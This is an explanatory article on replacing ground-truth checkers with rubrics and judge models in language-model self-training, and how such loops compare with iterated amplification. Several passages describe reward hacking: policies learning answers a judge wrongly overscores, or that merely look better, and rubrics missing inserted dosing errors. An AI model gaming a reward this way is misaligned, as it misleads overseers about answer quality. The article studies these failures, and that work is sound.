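# Replacing Ground-Truth Checkers with Rubrics and Judges: When Does Self-Training Become Iterated Amplification?

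## What does a checker do in self-training, and how does iterated amplification do without one?

Self-training methods improve a language model using answers it wrote itself. The model attempts many problems, some procedure separates the good attempts from the bad, and further training makes attempts like the good ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, this procedure can be a checker, a short program that decides correctness against ground truth. It compares a final number with an answer key or runs the submitted code against a set of tests.

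Most tasks have no ground truth to check answers against. No program can decide, for example, whether medical advice is sound or a research plan is worth following. For these non-verifiable tasks, developers have since about 2024 replaced the checker with a judge, a language model or person whose opinion of an answer becomes the training signal. The judge often scores answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. A loop in which one model learns from another model's opinions resembles iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described as a way to train a model on tasks too hard for any person to perform or grade. Many researchers now call it iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). How close the resemblance is depends on what a checker contributes to self-training and what IDA uses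 instead.

### Sampling, checking and training

The loop with a checker, verifier-filtered training, grew out of game-playing programs. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced a version called expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. A neural network, the "apprentice", proposed moves immediately, while a tree search, the "expert", chose moves slowly by simulating thousands of continuations. The apprentice learned to imitate the expert's choices and then guided the search towards promising moves, which made the search a stronger expert for the next round.

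With that second step, the search guided by the trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance, while doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. The method depends on the rules of Hex, which ensure that every simulated game ends with exactly one winner, so the search always has a true result to work back from.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *STaR*. They started with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question. The researchers discarded each attempt whose final answer didn't match the known one, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest. They had the new model answer the questions again, repeating this cycle until accuracy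 stopped rising.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, the method reached 72.5%. GPT-J trained directly on the answers, with no reasoning, reached 60.0%. A fine-tuned GPT-3, which is thirty times larger, reached 73.0%. Scores on school mathematics problems were much lower, with 10.7% for the method and 5.8% for GPT-J trained directly on the answers.

Two weaknesses showed up early. The first is that a problem the model never solves yields no training data, so the loop eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and training on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. The second weakness, which is harder to remove, is that the filter checks only the final answer. A blind guess on a five-option question is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning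 gets through. When they made the sampling more random to collect more correct answers, they got more answers that were right for the wrong reasons, and the resulting models were worse.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) later applied the same cycle in a different setting, training each generation of a model on validated planning solutions from earlier generations. The paper describes this as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward. It warns that when users do the selecting, nobody has written the reward down, and it may be difficult to control.

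The reward can also be explicit, as in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that outputs with a high reward become more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the case where a checker gives a fixed positive reward if the answer passes and zero if it fails. *STaR* had already pointed out that its filter approximates a reinforcement learning update with a reward of one or zero, since a reward of zero removes a failed attempt from the update just as the filter removes it from the training set.

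### How GRPO scores an answer against its neighbours

A reward of one or zero leaves a practical question open. Passing an easy problem is unremarkable and passing a hard one is informative, so the training algorithm needs some idea of how well the policy normally does on each problem. Older methods trained another network, often as large as the policy, to predict this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the estimate from the policy's own answers. The policy answers the same question several times, and each answer i, with reward r_i, receives an "advantage":

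A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a problem, and the checker gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The advantages depend on how many of the four are right:

| Right answers out of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
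|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

A single success among the four answers gets a strong push up, and a single failure gets a strong push down. When all four answers get the same reward, the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, so the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. STaR stalls in the same way when every attempt fails, but here learning also stops when every attempt succeeds. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists some later fixes: DAPO drops questions on which every attempt failed, and Dr. GRPO stops dividing by the standard deviation because the division introduces a bias.

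The full algorithm also caps how far one update can shift the probability of an answer, and it penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

Unlike a filter, GRPO makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments it did better than fine-tuning on correct answers alone. But the comparison wasn't clean, because the GRPO runs took their scores from a learned reward model, a neural network trained to predict the result of an answer-matching rule. GRPO accepts any number as a reward, and it used a model's estimates from the start.

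The best-known run with a real checker came a year later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model without any worked examples of reasoning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The rewards came from comparing final answers with ground truth, running code on test cases, and checking that the output had the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this stage because its researchers had found that they were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, in which the score rises without the answers getting better.

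### What the checker adds

The policy writes all the answers, so the new information in self-training comes from the checker's verdicts. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when the policy is right half the time. If the policy is right on one attempt in four, a verdict carries about 0.81 bits on average. If the policy is always right or always wrong, the verdict provides no information, which fits the zeros in the table above.

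In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds, with and without a checker to filter that output. Without the filter, the digits became blurry and lost their variety, but with it they grew sharper, until they looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

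Their theory explains where the improvement comes from using linear regression, where the task is to estimate an unknown vector of coefficients θ*. The filter, which Yi and colleagues call a verifier and which may be a person or a better model, has its own approximation of θ*, called θ_c. It accepts a synthetic data point only if the point lies close enough to what θ_c predicts. Filtering reduces random error at first, but over many rounds the model's estimate converges to θ_c. The strictness of the filter affects only how fast this happens. So in this setting the model ends up with the filter's knowledge, which is correct if θ_c equals θ*. This holds for an ideal checker but isn't guaranteed for a judge.

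Real checkers are imperfect too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the checker as a noisy channel with two error rates, one for rejecting correct answers and one for accepting wrong ones. The paper shows that correcting for those rates during training improves the results.

It is also unclear how much of the measured gain comes from the checker's verdicts. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) reports a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. In those models, at least, training must be bringing out something that was already there. Similarly, *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised its model's accuracy under majority voting but not the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. It concludes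 that training made correct answers more frequent without giving the model new fundamental abilities. This result comes from a single model with seven billion parameters, so it doesn't settle the question for larger ones. It does suggest that the checker's verdicts only identify which of the answers the policy can already produce are correct, and that training then makes those answers more frequent.

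Even that modest role seems hard to fill without a checker. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked training signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom. They found that demonstrated improvement followed this ranking, with self-training working where answers could be checked and degrading where they couldn't.

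### Amplification: building the signal from smaller questions

IDA starts from the tasks that are hardest to check. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system, which no program can score. A person's snap judgment may be poor, and waiting to see how the city fares takes a decade. But a person can break the question into smaller ones, such as what each design will cost, whom it will serve, and what could go wrong, and can weigh the answers once someone has supplied them.

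In IDA, the training answers come from a person, H, working with copies of the model, X. H receives a question, asks copies of X a series of subquestions, and combines their answers into a final answer. The composite of H and the copies of X is written Amplify^H(X). X is then trained to give the composite's answer in a single step. Answering with the composite is the amplification step, and training X on those answers is the distillation step. The improved X makes a better composite, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human answering with access to M.

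A person couldn't answer enough questions to train a neural network this way, so Christiano and colleagues added a second model, H', which learns to imitate H. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with the help of X, and the system records every subquestion H asks and every answer H gives.
2. H' trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H' takes over H's role and, again with the help of X, answers a much larger number of questions.
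4. X trains by ordinary supervised learning on the resulting pairs of question and answer.

H' has less to learn than X, since it only needs to split questions and combine answers. It also has to keep learning, because the subanswers it works with change as X improves.

In one experiment that shows the mechanism, a permutation σ rearranges 64 elements, and the question is where element x ends up after k applications of σ, for k up to 63. H can look up a single application. To find the result of four, H asks X where x goes after two, calls the answer y, and asks where y goes after two. X answers at random at first, but H can work out two or three applications from single lookups. Once X has learned to copy those answers, the composite of H and X can handle four to seven applications, and once X has learned these too, eight to fifteen. Five such levels cover every question. X always lags slightly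 behind the composite it imitates. The composite is slightly less accurate at each new level than X was at the level below, because one correct answer depends on several others.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested IDA on five toy problems of this kind. No person took part. A hand-coded algorithm played H and split the questions by fixed rules, and the number of calls to it measures how much outside help each task needed:

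| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k applications? | Do half the applications, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Look up the definition, then evaluate its two inputs | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
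| Shortest path | How far is it from one point of a network to another? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the remaining distance, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs matching a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by supervised learning on the true answers. IDA learned all five tasks, with modestly more training steps than supervised learning and about twice the computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while IDA needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of decomposition. X still trained on a huge number of question-and-answer pairs, but H' and X produced those themselves, so IDA needed at least several hundred times fewer examples from outside. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals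 with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, says the goal was to match supervised learning with less information.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged how much they had simplified. An algorithm decomposed the questions, so the experiments did not test whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks or whether a model could learn messy human decompositions. All five problems had known solutions, which made progress easy to measure but meant that none was the sort of task IDA is for. The training questions also have to cover every subquestion that H might ask. They did so from the start in the toy problems, but someone would have to arrange this in a realistic setting. The experiments support the narrower claim that a model can learn from a target that changes as the model improves, and that the process can remain stable.

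According to the paper's appendix, IDA still had access to some ground truth. When H asked a basic question, such as where a single application of σ sends x, it immediately got the correct answer, without involving X. The loop had no checker for its final answers, but it had true basic facts and a correct method for combining them. A person deciding between transit plans would have less reliable facts and a less reliable method for combining them.

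### No external objective, and a reward in place of answers

Christiano and colleagues called IDA very similar to expert iteration, with the key difference that IDA lacks an external objective. In Hex, the search improves on the apprentice by working towards a win, which the rules define. In IDA, a good answer is defined only implicitly, by how H splits questions and combines the answers, which for the transit plans includes value judgments about costs and risks. Christiano and colleagues added that with an external measure of quality, nobody would need a human decomposition, since a model could search for whatever scored best.

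Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compared iterated amplification (IDA) to DeepMind's Go program, whose network learns to predict the outcome of its own tree search. A commenter objected that the search works because someone eventually wins the game, which keeps the network grounded in reality. The commenter added that even two bad players produce a true result, and that IDA has no equivalent. A reply conceded that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and gave this as one reason to run experiments.

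In those experiments X learned by copying the composite's answers. The 2018 paper mentions another option, in which the composite defines a reward and X learns to maximise it by reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would work this way, but they didn't try it. With a reward, H and the copies of X only have to recognise a good answer, rather than write one. X could then find answers better than any the composite would have written, but also answers that merely look better to the composite. Training on rubrics and judges most resembles this reinforcement learning version.

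## How is a rubric or a judge model turned into a training reward?

Training on a rubric follows the same cycle as verifier-filtered training, except that each answer's score comes from a judge applying written criteria.

Training on written standards predates the current methods. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a short list of principles, had it criticise and rewrite its own answers to fit them, and fine-tuned it on the rewrites. The model then compared pairs of answers using the same kind of principles, and a second model learned from those comparisons to assign rewards. These general principles applied to every prompt, whereas current methods mostly use a separate rubric for each prompt, a practice that started in benchmarks.

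### HealthBench, a benchmark graded with rubrics

Many papers on rubric training report results on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it consists of 5,000 conversations in which a member of the public or a health professional consults a model, with a total of 48,562 criteria for grading the model's replies. Physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model generated most of the conversations from situations listed by physicians. A judge (GPT-4.1 in the original set-up) decides whether a reply meets each of its criteria.

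*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces one of the prompts, from a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A reply earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting that the person text less and call more. It loses 5 points for failing to advise getting professional help if certain symptoms worsen or numbness develops. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so a reply that meets it loses points.

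A conversation's score is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the sum of the positive weights, so it can be negative. The overall result is the average score across conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains.

### From a prompt to a policy update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned this kind of grading into a training signal. Their pipeline has six steps:

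1. The researchers collect prompts. They used about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer.
2. A stronger model writes a rubric for each prompt. GPT-4o (for medicine) or o3-mini (for science) received the question and the reference answer and produced a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall, meaning a common mistake.
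3. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the prompt.
4. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, assesses each answer using the rubric.
5. A formula, or the judge itself, turns the assessment into one number between 0 and 1.
6. GRPO compares the 16 numbers and updates the policy, exactly as it would with numbers from a checker.

One of the medical questions asks the policy how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood. The two most heavily weighted criteria require the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. That figure comes from the reference answer, so when the judge grades the dose, it does something close to checking an answer key. Gunjal and colleagues treat a checker as a special case of their method, a rubric with a single criterion that tests for a match with the known answer.

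### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine separate verdicts is a weighted average. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it so that faults count in the same direction as merits. They reword each fault as something to avoid and use the size of its weight without the minus sign:

R = Σ |w_j| z_j / Σ |w_j|

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and z_j is 1 if the answer meets the criterion (or avoids the fault) and 0 otherwise.

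Suppose a rubric has three merits with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one fault with weight −4. An answer that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14, or 11/14. If the judge wrongly credits the second criterion too, the score becomes 14/14, and the answer looks perfect. HealthBench's formula, which divides by the positive weights only, gives different numbers for the same answers:

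| Answer | Dividing by all weights | Dividing by positive weights |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first and third criteria, avoids the fault | 11/14 = 0.79 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| The same answer, with the second criterion wrongly credited | 14/14 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Meets the first and third criteria, commits the fault | 7/14 = 0.50 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Meets nothing, avoids the fault | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0 |
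| Meets nothing, commits the fault | 0 | −4/10 = −0.40 |

Under GRPO, both versions in the table give every answer the same advantage. Multiplying a right-hand score by 10, adding 4 and dividing by 14 gives the left-hand score, and GRPO's advantage formula cancels any such rescaling. The advantages differ only if the training code clips negative scores, as the formula in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) does, or omits the division by the standard deviation.

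That division also magnifies small errors by the judge. If the judge scores three of four equally good answers 11/14 and mistakenly scores the fourth 14/14, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. These are the same values as when a checker marks one answer in four correct. They would not change if the wrongly credited criterion had a weight of 1 instead of 3. A policy can learn to produce answers that the judge mistakenly scores too high.

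The exact weights seem to matter less than the range of criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained policy scored 38.8% on a held-out part of HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Leaving out the pitfall criteria made no difference, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the model-written pitfalls were too vague to penalise real mistakes, since writing good ones requires predicting what the policy will get wrong.

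Another weakness of a weighted sum is that several minor merits can make up for a serious failure. In the example above, an answer that fails the most important criterion but meets all the others still scores 9/14. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. They also check each criterion with a program where possible. A model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, without seeing the correct value, and ordinary code compares the two. A judge handles only the remaining criteria.

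Yu and colleagues trained a vision-language model this way on three sets of questions. Its average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with training on a final-answer checker alone. When only parts of a task are verifiable, a rubric can use a checker for those parts.

### One overall score, separate verdicts or pairs

The simplest judge-based reward uses no rubric at all. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this as a baseline, along with a version in which the judge also saw the reference answer. They compared these baselines with three ways of using criteria:

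- One version applied the same four general criteria to every prompt, such as whether the answer is concise and free of factual errors.
- Another used the prompt's own rubric, with a separate verdict on each criterion and a weighted sum.
- The last gave the judge the prompt's whole rubric but asked for a single mark from 1 to 10.

The last version did best overall. Compared with the judge that had neither rubric nor reference answer, it produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its advantage over the judge with a reference answer was small but consistent. The four general criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because they missed what each question required.

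The single mark's advantage over the weighted sum is somewhat surprising, because there are good reasons to judge each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that when a judge assesses everything at once, its rating of one quality, such as fluency, affects its rating of another, such as accuracy. Separate verdicts also show which criteria the judge applies unreliably. Their software makes a separate model call for every criterion, which costs more than a single call.

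Yes-or-no questions may also be easier to judge than graded scales. On 100 invented chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy 87% of the time. On four graded qualities, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was rarely more than one step off. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against generalising from this because they tested only one yes-or-no criterion.

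Gunjal and colleagues say that hand-set weights can be brittle, which may explain their result. The result comes from one small policy and one judge model, and they say the choice between the two methods depends on the application.

A third design compares answers with each other. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that absolute scores require a judge to keep the same standard across different prompts and calls, which is hard for open-ended work. In their method, a model first lists the meaningful differences between two answers and then writes a rubric for that pair. For each criterion, the judge gives a number v_k from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). The result is again a weighted average:

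s = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k

The system picks one answer at random from a group of 16 as an anchor and compares the other 15 with it, which takes 15 comparisons rather than the 120 needed to compare every pair. Jia and colleagues report steady gains when these comparisons replaced an ordinary reward model.

Pairwise comparison provides less information than scoring each answer separately. Xie and colleagues point out that separate scores for two answers always yield a ranking, but a ranking doesn't show which criteria either answer met.

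Xie and colleagues also replaced the judge's written verdict with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from a small model's internal activations. Training a policy with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised its rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594, and judging took more than ten times as long.

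A probe on the eight-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4o more often than the small probe did, yet the policy trained on it reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probe gave too many answers nearly full marks, so GRPO had little difference in scores to learn from. If that is right, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't reliably predict how well it will train a policy.

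### Who writes the rubric

Physicians' time is expensive, so most training rubrics come from models. To find out what this costs, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different training signals, then tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
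| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with a plain overall mark, a reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12. Physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics that a model derived from reference answers, even though physicians had also written the criteria for the test.

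Without a reference answer, it made little difference which model wrote the rubric. Rubrics from six models, one with seven billion parameters, led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. The reference answer seems to supply something that a more capable rubric writer can't fully replace. It also comes from outside the loop, so a policy trained on rubrics written with a reference answer still depends on an expert, much as STaR depended on its answer key. Only rubrics that a model writes without a reference answer remove that dependence.

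Rubrics can also change during training. A fixed rubric stops being useful to GRPO once every answer in a group satisfies it, because the answers then all get the same score. Jia and colleagues cite several projects that refine rubrics or draw out new criteria as training goes on. Xie and colleagues cite another, DR Tulu, which uses "evolving rubrics" to train a model for research tasks.

The *Open Rubric System* generates new criteria for each pair of answers, following a fixed guideline on how to write rubrics. A search produced the general part of that guideline before training. One model proposed edits, and the search kept the versions that made a judge agree most often with people's choices in about 2,000 pairs of answers. These human preferences are the outside information here.

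### RubricHub and the rubric as a filter

A rubric score can also decide which answers go into a training set. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used rubrics first as a filter and then as a reward.

One project began by generating rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote candidate criteria for each prompt, given a sample answer. A model merged the lists, then examined two of the best available answers and added stricter criteria to separate excellent answers from exceptional ones. For code, a criterion about correctness might become one about handling unusual inputs efficiently. Medical and writing prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each. In a comparison using reinforcement learning alone, a policy trained on these rubrics scored 66.2 on HealthBench, compared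 with 60.9 for one trained on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step.

In the filtering stage, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each prompt, and a judge scored them against the rubric. Li and colleagues kept the best answer if it earned more than 60% of the available points and otherwise dropped the prompt. They then fine-tuned the policy on about 30,000 answers kept this way.

This stage uses the filter from *STaR* but replaces the match with the known answer with a rubric score, so it directly extends verifier-filtered training. But the answers came from GPT-5.1, a far stronger model than the policy, so the stage is also distillation. It doesn't show that a policy can improve by filtering its own answers with a rubric.

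When Li and colleagues raised the number of candidate answers per prompt from 1 to 12, the average score of the answers the filter selected rose from 63.5 to 79.5 on the training rubrics. The model fine-tuned on those answers improved by much less on HealthBench, from 43.6 to 48.8.

The reinforcement learning stage used the policy's own answers, eight per prompt, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B as the judge. Li and colleagues used only positive criteria. With penalties included, the HealthBench score was 63.2 instead of 66.2, which they attribute to judges being less accurate about faults. The results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B include two rubric-graded tests, HealthBench and ResearchQA (a set of scholarly questions), and one test with known answers:

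| Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 22.8 | 54.9 | 38.8 |
| After filtering only | 44.4 | 74.2 | 45.8 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 66.2 | 85.5 | 58.4 |
| After both stages | 69.3 | 86.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 46.7 | 65.9 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 77.6 | 85.7 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that their small model beat GPT-5 on HealthBench. It also beat GPT-5 on ResearchQA, but was still 27 points behind on GPQA-Diamond.

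### Why known answers are stronger evidence

A rubric-graded benchmark measures the same skill the policy practised in training, which is satisfying lists of criteria as a judge model applies them. In the main experiment of *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so any bias it has could raise both the rewards and the HealthBench scores. RubricHub took some of its training questions from the ResearchQA dataset. On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

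The difference was clear in Qwen3-4B, the smaller model that Li and colleagues trained. After the filtering stage, its HealthBench score had risen from 0.1 to 39.4, while its GPQA-Diamond score had slipped from 36.2 to 34.7. The starting score of 0.1 suggests that the untrained model could barely hold a conversation, and much of the gain probably came from learning to give a proper reply. Reinforcement learning later raised its GPQA-Diamond score to 48.5, a real improvement on questions with known answers.

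Xie and colleagues saw a similar imbalance. Their policy's rubric score nearly tripled, but its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose only from 33.5% to 38.8%, or about ten more correct answers out of 198 questions.

Rubric scores can also miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took OpenAI o3's answers to HealthBench questions and had another model insert a single clinical mistake into each, such as a wrong dose. They scored both versions with the same rubric and judge. Ties were the most common result. With each tie counted as half a win, the original beat the altered version 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

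Clinicians reviewed a sample of the mistakes, and in 80.3% of reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Dosage errors were among the hardest for rubrics to catch, because nobody can list every wrong number in advance. A policy trained on such rubrics would lose little or no reward for making these errors.

The verdict is uncertain even when a criterion covers the right point. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases analysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.709 on a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, where 1 is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a nearly identical 0.707 from a later check.

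The wording of a rubric can change scores as well. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) took criteria that each bundled several requirements and split them into separate, equally weighted ones. Model scores changed even though the answers and the judge stayed the same, and whether scores rose or fell depended on the benchmark.

Multiple-choice science questions test a much narrower skill than giving good medical advice, so they can't replace rubric-graded tests. Human comparisons can measure part of what those questions miss. Members of Xie's team compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's in 72 of 100 cases.

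## In what ways does a judge-trained loop resemble iterated amplification?

In the reinforcement learning version of IDA, a model M learns to maximise a reward set by Amp(M), a person who judges M's answers with help from copies of M. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* calls this approval-based amplification. If a judge model with a rubric replaces that person, the loop becomes ordinary rubric training.

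The policy corresponds to X. The policy and the judge together correspond to the composite, because the policy writes several answers and the judge picks out the good ones, which are better on average than the policy's usual output. The training update corresponds to distillation, since the policy learns to produce such answers directly, without the judge's selection.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formula that keeps the two steps apart. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a model f, and let J(f[w]) be the average after a judge has reweighted them, for instance by discarding every answer below some score. Then

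J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ (J(f[w]) − J(f)) − ε

The term in brackets measures how much the judge's selection adds, and ε is the most that the training update can lose. Similarly, in IDA, X improves only if the composite beats X and training transfers that advantage to X. The advantage can be small. Christiano and colleagues say that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth training on.

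The two methods are less alike in how they produce better answers. In iterated amplification, H and the copies of X together write a new answer, which may contain points that no single copy would have found, whereas a judge can only choose among answers that the policy has already written.

A rubric divides the grading into parts, rather than the task itself, and usually does so only once. H can keep dividing the task. For the transit plans, H can split the question of construction costs into finding comparable projects, estimating what each cost, and asking how the new project differs. H also decides how to weigh the answers after seeing them, whereas a weighted sum of rubric scores fixes the trade-offs in advance.

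The largest difference is that in IDA the composite contains the current X, so a better X produces a better training signal in the next round. In most rubric training, the judge is a separate, fixed model. Whether such a loop amplifies anything depends on where the judge's information comes from.

### Knowledge from a stronger model or from people

If a stronger model does the judging, the loop is a form of teacher-student distillation in which the policy learns from the teacher's judgments of answers instead of copying the teacher's own answers. As in the reinforcement learning version of IDA, the policy may come to write better answers than the teacher would. But the reward doesn't teach it distinctions that the teacher fails to make. In Yi and colleagues' linear regression model, training converged to the knowledge built into the filter, and further progress would have required a better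 filter. Song and colleagues point out that developers whose policy is already at the frontier have no stronger model to use as a judge.

Human-written rubrics and reference answers reintroduce ground truth into the loop. The rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question, for example, contained the correct dose. For questions that call for a fixed final answer, a rubric-writing prompt in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) suggests an essential criterion such as "Includes a clear statement 'The final answer is (B)'".

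The two outside sources often mix. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had GPT-5 attempt each of about 16,000 problems several times, then used the known answers to separate the correct attempts from the flawed ones. GPT-5 read both groups and wrote criteria that captured the difference. Those criteria draw on both GPT-5's knowledge and the answer key.

Human knowledge can also enter earlier, while the judge is being trained. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a judge to propose its own rubric and then choose between two responses. The judge learns from a "self-teacher" that also sees expert criteria, each labelled with the response it favours. The method is a kind of self-distillation, but the expert criteria come from outside the model.

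Gains from loops like these reveal little about how far a policy could get on tasks for which nobody has a reference answer.

### The policy alone and the generation-verification gap

A policy that judges its own answers without help can improve only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. The size of this advantage is the generation-verification gap, which Song and colleagues define as J(f[w]) − J(f), the term in brackets above.

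Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a question and 40 of them are right. The gap depends on which answers the judge accepts:

| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 40) | Wrong answers accepted (of 60) | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 40 | 0 | 100% | +60 |
| Useful but fallible judge | 32 | 18 | 64% | +24 |
| Random choice | 20 | 30 | 40% | 0 |
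| Judge that prefers wrong answers | 12 | 48 | 20% | −20 |

A policy that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one point, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. For the fallible judge this is 24/60, or 40%.

If the policy learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, it will be right 64% of the time in the next round. Whether the judge can improve on that depends on whether its mistakes are random. If they are, and it again accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the accuracy of the accepted answers rises to about 83%. If the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, those are the only wrong answers left, so they all pass again and the gap is zero.

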